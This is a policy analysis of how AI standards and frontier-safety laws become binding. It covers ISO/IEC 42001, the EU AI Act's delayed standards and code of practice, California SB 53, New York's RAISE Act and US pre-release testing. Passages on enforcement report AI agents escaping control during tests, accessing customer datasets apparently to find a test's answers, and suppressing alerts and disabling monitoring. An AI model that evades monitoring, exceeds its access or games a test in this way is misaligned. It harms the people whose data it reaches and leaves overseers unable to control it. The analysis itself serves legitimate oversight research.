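ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their best-known AI standard, in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI: setting a policy, assessing risks, assigning responsibilities, auditing itself and correcting the problems it finds. A certification firm can inspect the organisation and issue a certificate, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate is evidence of an orderly process, but the standard has the same weakness as any process rule because it sets no test that a model must pass.

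The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023, often appears beside ISO/IEC 42001 in legislation. It is guidance rather than a consensus standard, because NIST consulted widely but wrote the text itself, without a ballot of members. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists help with biological and chemical weapons among the risks and suggests actions for developers, but does not define what results a system must achieve to pass.

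In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, develops AI standards. The Commission has asked it for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. All ten concern high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement.

No published consensus standard appears to cover catastrophic risk from frontier models. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, counts 62 published AI standards and related documents at the two committees and 83 in development. The major titles it lists cover topics such as terminology, data quality, bias and logging. The closest to catastrophic risk are guidance on the risks of generative AI and a series on testing, both unfinished. A developer could apply a general risk-management standard to a frontier model, but it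 would still have to set its own limit on how much help the model could give with a biological weapon.

The gap won't close soon in Europe. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models. A legislature that wanted to make a frontier safety standard binding today would have no suitable text to cite.

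### How a voluntary document becomes binding

The history of steam boiler rules shows how an engineering document can become law. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts wrote boiler rules two years later, and other states began to write different ones, so a boiler built for one state could be illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 and published a common code in 1915. ASME couldn't compel anyone to follow the code, but states and cities made it binding by naming it in their own laws.

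Boiler manufacturers had a commercial reason to want a single code, as AI developers facing several states' rules do now. But boiler engineers could calculate how much pressure a riveted seam would bear, while AI testers have no equally dependable way to assess the risk of loss of control.

The boiler laws are an early case of incorporation by reference. In the US federal system, an agency picks an edition of a standard, proposes a rule that names it and takes public comments. It must then show the Office of the Federal Register that people affected by the rule can reasonably obtain the standard. Once the final rule takes effect, the standard is as binding as if the agency had written its text into the rule. A 1995 statute directs federal agencies to use consensus standards in place of their own where practical.

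The rule covers only the named edition, so when the standards body publishes a better one, the agency has to amend its rule to adopt it. This is a problem for AI because tests go out of date quickly. A legislature could try to adopt all future editions automatically, but that would let a private body change the law, and American constitutional law limits such delegation.

The EU usually gives standards legal force through a presumption of conformity, which leaves them voluntary. The statute sets broad requirements, and the Commission asks the European standards bodies to turn them into technical specifications. The Commission checks the finished standard against the statute and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex shows which clause of the standard covers which legal requirement. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet those requirements, and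 an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. A company may use another method, but must then show that it meets the requirements.

The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. A company that follows a standard covering only record-keeping, for example, is not presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements. The European Parliament or a member state can also object to a standard after it has been cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

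A standard can matter in court even if no legislation refers to it. Someone injured by an AI system can sue the developer for negligence, but must show that the developer's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Ignoring a standard that other developers follow is evidence of carelessness, and following it is evidence of care, though neither is decisive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. Courts can use a standard in this way only after someone has been hurt, although the prospect of a lawsuit may influence a developer or its insurer before release.

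Legislators can strengthen the developer's side of that argument by making compliance a statutory defence. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach can defend itself against negligence and similar claims by proving that its written cybersecurity programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A similar 2025 Texas law on AI protects a developer that finds its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's supplement on generative AI or a comparable framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first enacted, named both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

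Companies like this arrangement because it gives them a legal defence if they follow a standard, without requiring them to follow it. But a company could get strong protection by meeting a weak standard, so for catastrophic risks a legislature should probably allow the defence only for standards that a model can fail.

Governments can also make a standard binding through the contracts they sign as customers. An agency puts the standard in its tender, the supplier accepts it in the contract, and the agency can withhold payment or cancel if the supplier doesn't comply. The US Defense Department, for example, requires contractors that hold certain sensitive information to follow NIST's cybersecurity guidance, and a contractor that lies about it risks a fraud claim. Contract terms are quicker to adopt than a statute, but they bind only companies that want the business. A developer could also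 meet them for the government's version of a model while selling a less protected one to everyone else.

### The EU's late standards

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and asked for the standards by April 2025. That month the two bodies told Euronews that they were behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which the standards bodies also missed.

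In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then see them for final comments. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. This saves months, but the first version to gain legal force could contain faults that commenters had already pointed out.

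So far only EN 18286 has completed this process. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard governs how a company organises its work and leaves accuracy, robustness and most other technical matters to the unfinished standards, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in announcing that "This standard changes everything."

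Those standards were still in development in October 2026. The risk management draft went out for enquiry in May, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The cybersecurity draft went out the same month, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* forecasts publication in January 2027. The logging draft reached enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after its due date, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the expected publication date. On those forecasts, the cybersecurity and logging drafts will both miss the target of late 2026.

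The delay changed the law itself. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, EU legislators postponed them in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
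| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators gave three reasons for the postponement: late standards, missing guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities. They did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

Because the standards are voluntary, companies could have complied with the law without them. But each would have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight meant and defend its answer to a regulator, which would have been hardest for small firms. The legislators' concern about cost was therefore reasonable. Still, it is uncomfortable that a public law took effect more than a year late after two private organisations missed their deadlines. Nothing suggests that anyone stalled on purpose, but companies that dislike a rule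 now know that slow committee work can delay it.

The Commission had proposed starting the duties once the standards and other support were ready, with a final cut-off date. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which removes some of the incentive to stall. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU only gained time without fixing that problem.

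The new timetable is also tight. The Commission took 94 days to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If the logging standard appears on 30 May 2027 and the Commission takes as long to cite it, the standard will gain legal force at the start of September, leaving companies three months before the first duties apply.

### Private texts as public law

In October 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard, even though a private body had written it, because such a standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it. The case began after James Elliott Construction used crushed rock from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The two companies fought over whether the rock met a European standard for such material, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret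 that standard.

The Commission therefore accepts that it must monitor the standards bodies in detail and check their final drafts. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers, without drafting or voting. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts then in progress and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet Article 17, because ISO's management standards treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to people.

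If a standard is part of the law, people should presumably be able to read it without paying. Carl Malamud, an American campaigner who founded the non-profit Public.Resource.Org, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions and found an overriding public interest in disclosure, as Euronews (2024) reported. The judgment gives the public access to standards with legal effect but doesn't abolish copyright in them.

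American courts reached a similar result through copyright law. In 2013 ASTM, which writes standards for materials and products, and two other standards organisations sued Public.Resource.Org for posting their documents online, arguing that they needed the sales to pay for their work. In September 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that non-commercial posting of standards that the government has incorporated into law is fair use. The organisations had produced no economic analysis showing that the postings hurt them, even though Public.Resource.Org had been posting such documents for 15 years. That weakens the argument that free access would ruin standards bodies, though the loss could grow if large commercial sites were allowed to do the same.

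Neither ruling gives the public access to the drafting process. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the minutes of a JTC 21 working group and the experts' affiliations, but the Commission replied that it didn't hold them. On the committee's online platform, Commission officials can see which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. The Commission also argues that the Malamud judgment doesn't cover drafts, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited.

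That may be sound law, but the experts have already made their choices by the time a standard is cited. The public can comment during the enquiry, but without knowing who wrote the text or which alternatives they rejected. In a follow-up letter, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that important questions about transparency remained, given the standards' legal status. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

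### Whether standards bodies suit AI safety

Critics call standards bodies too slow for AI, and the European record supports them. EN 18286 took nearly 38 months from the Commission's request. But part of that delay came from an unrealistic first deadline, which allowed only 23 months when an ISO standard normally takes about 36. A government agency isn't necessarily much faster. NIST took two years to write its framework, which contains no binding requirements. Even two years is too long to develop a specific test for frontier models. Standards bodies could still be useful for parts that change slowly, such as how to report a result or how much access testers need.

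The evidence on industry dominance is mixed. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and only 9% represented civil society, according to a summary, *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The two counts used different methods, and "independent" could include consultants with corporate clients. Affiliations are confidential, so outsiders can't resolve the question.

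Headcounts may also be the wrong measure, since the people who write the drafts have more influence than those who occasionally attend. Small-business and consumer groups have a larger role in drafting than the critics suggest. SBS, a small-business group, leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management. ANEC, a consumer group, has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the start, as it recounts in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission replies that companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. This is true, and it justifies including them, but it doesn't justify keeping their names secret.

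The problem would be worse for frontier AI. Thousands of firms make or use hiring software, so their interests partly offset one another, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they employ many of the people who know how to test those models. A committee on frontier safety would need much more public money for independent specialists than the present grants provide.

The objection about value judgements is the hardest to answer. Engineers can agree on how to measure whether a hiring system rejects more women than men, but how large a difference the law should tolerate is a political question. The Ombudsman said something similar in her letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which noted that the AI standards require broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones. The Commission answers that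 the legislature has already set the essential requirements and that it will check each standard against them. But when the statute requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, that check leaves the experts much freedom.

It would be better if elected legislators, or a regulator answerable to them, set the limit and left the measurement to the standards body. Statisticians can work out how many attempts it takes to show a failure rate below 1%, but they have no special authority to decide that 1% is acceptable when the failure might help someone build a weapon.

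If the standards bodies fail, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, and a company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and the bodies must have refused, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate text. There must also be no likely citation of a standard within a reasonable time. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. With the main drafts already out for comment, starting again would probably take longer than finishing them. The power still gives the committees a reason to deliver a text the Commission can accept.

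Article 41 also covers general-purpose models, but the Commission can't use it for them until it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have failed to deliver one. The Commission has made no such request, so frontier models have no harmonised standard and the Commission can't yet write a substitute. It directs the models' developers to the voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

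## Making companies' own safety policies enforceable

Legislators have no consensus standard for frontier models that they can cite, so they have mostly relied on developers' existing safety frameworks. Such laws require a developer to write, publish and follow a framework, which makes it illegal for a company to violate its own commitments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's version as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can evaluate and the state can enforce.

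Legislators can act quickly this way because nobody has to agree on a test first. Companies can also improve their methods without waiting for a new statute. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Enforcing companies' own policies gives them a reason to promise less, because modest promises are easier to keep. Suppose two developers each find that a new model doubles a novice's success rate in a simulated cyberattack. The first company's framework forbids release at that level until its filters pass a demanding test. The second's says only that it will "consider appropriate safeguards". If each company releases its model before its filters pass such a test, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the danger is the same. A lawyer for the first company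 would advise it to write a vaguer framework. Something similar happened with privacy policies. American regulators have sued companies since the 1990s for breaking their own policies, and many of these policies now promise very little.

A company can also change a commitment it is about to break. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stopped requiring protection against most sophisticated insiders. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, accepts that Anthropic may really have changed its mind about the risk. But given the timing, he suspects that Anthropic had found the protection harder to build than it expected and chose to change its commitment rather than violate it. A company that did this would still comply with a law that enforces only the current version of its framework.

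### One model under the EU's code of practice

The EU also relies on company-written frameworks, but its AI Act imposes duties that a company can't change. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain security. The code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Nine experts led the drafting, which took about ten months, four drafts and more than ten workshops with developers. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is longer than either of the other two, on transparency and copyright, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

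A developer that has signed the code might plan to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU's threshold. It would first notify the Commission, possibly before training starts. It would also write a safety and security framework and give the AI Office access to it. The framework sets out how the developer will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept. During training, the developer would periodically run light tests for unexpected capabilities.

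Before release, the developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk might happen. Campos thinks the scenarios are a large improvement. Companies used to choose which risks to test for and refer vaguely to "bio threats", which made it hard for outsiders to argue that a threshold was too high.

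Next, the developer analyzes the risks. It runs benchmarks, has specialists attack the model, and may measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. It then estimates the probability and severity of each risk. The code allows rough ranges. In Campos's example, a company might estimate a 1% to 10% chance that someone will misuse the model to kill more than a thousand people. He expects that companies won't publish such figures, because they would look terrible, but he thinks it's valuable for governments to have them.

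The developer compares each risk estimate with acceptance criteria it wrote in advance. The criteria must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. If a risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the analysis, and it should release the model only when every risk is acceptable. CSET points out that setting the criteria early prevents a company from raising its risk tolerance just before a launch. But each company chooses how much risk to accept, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

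The code works much more like an outside standard on security, because it sets the goal itself. A signatory must protect its model weights against thieves who don't work for a state, including insiders, but may choose how. Anthropic signed the code a few months after it narrowed its own insider protections, and it can't remove the code's goal by publishing a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

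Finally, the developer writes a model report that explains, with evidence, why it considers the risks acceptable. The AI Office should receive it by the time the model goes on the market, but the code lets a developer acting in good faith send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply in either case. If it releases smaller models with similar safeguards alongside its main one, it can rely largely on the main model's assessment for them.

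After release, the developer must still monitor how people use the model and report serious incidents, with a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if a model could be riskier than those already on the EU market, and only as far as the summaries help to assess or reduce the risk.

Campos guessed in August 2025 that companies would have to fulfil about three-quarters of the commitments by mid-2026. In July 2026, the experts who graded companies for the AI Safety Index still found some frameworks without numerical thresholds or independent audits. This suggests that progress has been slower than he hoped, though the index is an imperfect test of his guess because it also covers companies outside the code.

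### What signing the code changes

Campos lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter. Mistral also signed, but Meta refused.

Until a harmonised standard exists, a signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission can still find that the signatory's measures fall short, so this is weaker than a presumption of conformity, which is what CSET calls it. The Commission may also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

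Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories, but it must show that it meets them by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the code, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. The code therefore influences what regulators expect even from a company that rejected it. Campos said Meta might try to avoid the issue by putting a notice on its download page telling people not to deploy the model in the EU, but he doubted that the AI Office would accept this.

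### Enforcement in the EU

The Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales, or withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined €300 million, about 11 days of sales.

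The first cases concern the Hugging Face attack and the unauthorised access by Anthropic's models. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies but said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

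On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its requests. It had also asked whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU.

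The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The text partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to mean planned trials, and nobody planned for these agents to reach the internet. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. It would be strange to impose that duty and then exempt nearly everything a developer does before release. The exemption also seems less likely to apply if the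 model under test was already on sale in some form. If the lawyers are right, though, the EU can penalise a developer for releasing a model without adequate tests but not for losing control of it while testing.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

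| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers write, publish and follow one | Same, described "in detail" | Required |
| Disclosure | Report before or at release | Same, plus a company filing with the state | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Required |
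| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027 |

In California, a company's framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, but the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York's wording is slightly more demanding, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks identical. A company there has to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. If a court gives weight to this difference in wording, a framework in which a company merely promises to consider safeguards would be harder to defend in New York.

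Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, only disclosure of any part that outside assessors played.

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is less than an hour's revenue, and New York's maximum of $3 million for repeat violations is less than three hours'. SB 53's penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it for failing to publish their basic report or disclose a critical incident.

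Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But it can apparently change the framework, release a model that the old version would have blocked, and explain the change a few weeks later. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives a company some reason to be careful about what it claims, though it can avoid violating the ban by claiming less.

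The two states differ more in administration. New York's law covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state and exempts universities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The law also gives a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. Only California's law protects whistleblowers.

New York's new office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

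### What happened to New York's ban

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban and brought the Act closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's amending text repealed the original article and replaced it with one covering transparency, incident reporting, company disclosures, penalties and rulemaking. The new article's preamble says that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", a phrase that also appears in SB 53, but this statement of intent does not create a duty.

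The only remaining condition for deploying a model is that its large developer keep a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must also pay its required share and renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the reported information changes, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

By removing the original ban, New York gave up the only clause that addressed whether a model was safe enough to release. There was a reasonable case against the ban, because "unreasonable risk" gives a developer little idea of what evidence would be enough, and a court might disagree with the developer's judgement only after an accident. But the legislature could have kept the ban and let the new office define unreasonable risk.

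### Who checks that companies keep their promises

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would depend on someone noticing a broken promise, through press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

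The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study, *Trust but Verify*, takes a more favourable view. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence while the risks are still uncertain. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they hold much of the expertise, and public bodies verify their claims. They call the law a critical first step and conclude that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. They also expect many governments to want assurance that a model has passed suitable tests before they allow its deployment, an assurance SB 53 doesn't provide.

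Some of the study's authors have a stake in this approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the expert group whose report inspired SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen now works at the California office that receives the incident reports. The study still identifies much the same gap as the law's critics do.

The statute's text supports the critics' point about verification. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers, but gives it no power to inspect a laboratory or test a model. The public can't request the summaries of internal risk assessments that developers send to the office, although an earlier draft would have made those assessments public. Officials will publish information about incidents every year, starting in 2027, but without identifying the companies involved.

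California has begun to build a system of outside checks through two laws signed in 2026, which create state-approved verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire a verification organisation or an auditor, and the registry doesn't start until 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

### How close these laws come to a pre-release standard

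California, New York and the EU all impose duties on developers when they release a model, but none requires them to wait for permission. None of the three American states is known to run an approval system. In California, a developer can publish its transparency report when it launches the model, so an official who reads something alarming in it is too late to prevent the release.

The duty to follow a framework can be stronger than the duty to disclose. If a company has promised not to release a model above a certain threshold, SB 53 makes that promise a binding pre-release requirement. Most of the frameworks METR surveyed contain conditions like this. But a company can remove such a condition, as Anthropic did with much of its promise in February 2026, and the law sets no minimum that every framework must contain. Moses concludes that California sets no substantive standard that a frontier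 model must meet before release.

The EU comes closer because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks whatever they promise in their own frameworks. Even if a company fully followed its own criteria, the Commission could decide that it accepted too much risk and order it to withdraw the model. This standard is set outside the company, but it is vague, and the Commission has not yet shown how strictly it will apply it. The developer still decides first whether to release the model.

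Relying on companies' own frameworks makes the most sense for loss of control, because nobody can measure that risk well yet. Specialists can already test safeguards against misuse, so letting each company choose its own limit for that risk mainly benefits the least careful company.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's incident rules, partly because legislators had narrowed several categories to incidents that cause actual harm. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, therefore had to use laws that apply to businesses of any kind. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

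Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint also cites OpenAI's report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

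OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had added since July. The company says the incident did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

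A deception claim, like SB 53, holds a company to what it told the public, and a state can bring one without any law on AI. SB 53 adds a duty to make safety promises. Without that duty, a company that said nothing about safety would have little to be held to. Voluntary statements can still have legal consequences, so the White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026 may matter more in court than their texts suggest.

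The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. Bonta has to show that OpenAI interfered with rights shared by the community or a large number of people, but the direct victims were one company and some of its customers. He argues that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure and the wider public at risk. If a judge accepts that argument, a developer could be liable for dangerous testing that has caused nothing worse than a data breach.

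The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted only the 53 or so undisclosed incidents, the total would be about $265,000. But courts can count much more broadly. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on false advertising. The trial judge in that case had counted each misleading communication separately. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

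The request for a court order matters more for safety because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it isolates and monitors its agents. The company would then be bound by a standard it hadn't written. But the standard would apply only to OpenAI and would come long after the attack. Rivals with the same weaknesses would have good reason to consider it, but they wouldn't have to follow it.

### The California bills of December 2026

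Newsom had already ordered a review of the state's laws in September. The resulting recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would abandon SB 53's central idea of letting AI companies set their own standards. The state would instead set baseline standards for all of them. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

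On 7 December, legislators introduced two bills based largely on these recommendations. One of them, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), would rewrite SB 53 and require developers to assess and address severe threats before they release a model or use it internally. State-assigned evaluators would oversee large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The bill would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

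AB 1 would fix several of the weaknesses described above. An assessor inside the company could learn about a dangerous result before release, when the state could still act on it, and the duty to address threats would not depend on what the company had promised. But it would still be weaker than licensing, because a developer could go ahead unless officials intervened. The state would have to recognise the danger in time and be willing to stop a very powerful company.

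SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, would regulate the pace of AI development. Developers would report monthly how they divide their computing resources among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. The state could limit the computing used for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research.

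Limits on shares would still let a company expand its research if it expanded everything else as well. Companies would also have an incentive to label ordinary research as safety work, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Mowshowitz expects serious objections to the bill's main provisions but supports it because he thinks AI could begin improving itself within a year. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier.

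Several employees of leading laboratories have welcomed the bills, though their employers haven't necessarily done so. One OpenAI employee liked AB 1 but had doubts about SB 27's limits on shares of computing. Bonta, who is suing OpenAI under general business law, is a sponsor of both bills, which are designed specifically for the problem.

The timetable may be the bills' biggest weakness. A California bill normally takes effect the January after it passes, which for these would be January 2028. They would probably need an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote to take effect sooner. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which also sponsors both bills, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, so bills passed on the ordinary schedule could take effect after the process they are meant to control has begun.

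## Government review before release in the United States and China

Officials in the United States and China already examine some AI models before the public can use them. China does this under published rules that cover nearly every public chatbot. The American system is not based on a statute and covers only a few leading developers. It grew out of testing agreements, an executive order and a sudden use of export controls in June 2026.

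### CAISI's testing agreements

American testing began with agreements signed in August 2024, in which OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the government's testing centre, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include other frontier developers. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the government technology site MeriTalk.

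Developers often give CAISI access to models with weaker safeguards or none, so that its staff can see what the models could do for someone who got past the safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The stated aims are to share information and encourage voluntary improvements. The developer receives the results and decides whether to release the model, and a poor result doesn't legally prevent it from doing so.

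### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a small group of partners, under Project Glasswing. The model's ability to find software flaws alarmed US officials. By early May the White House's cyber office was drafting a framework that would have the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

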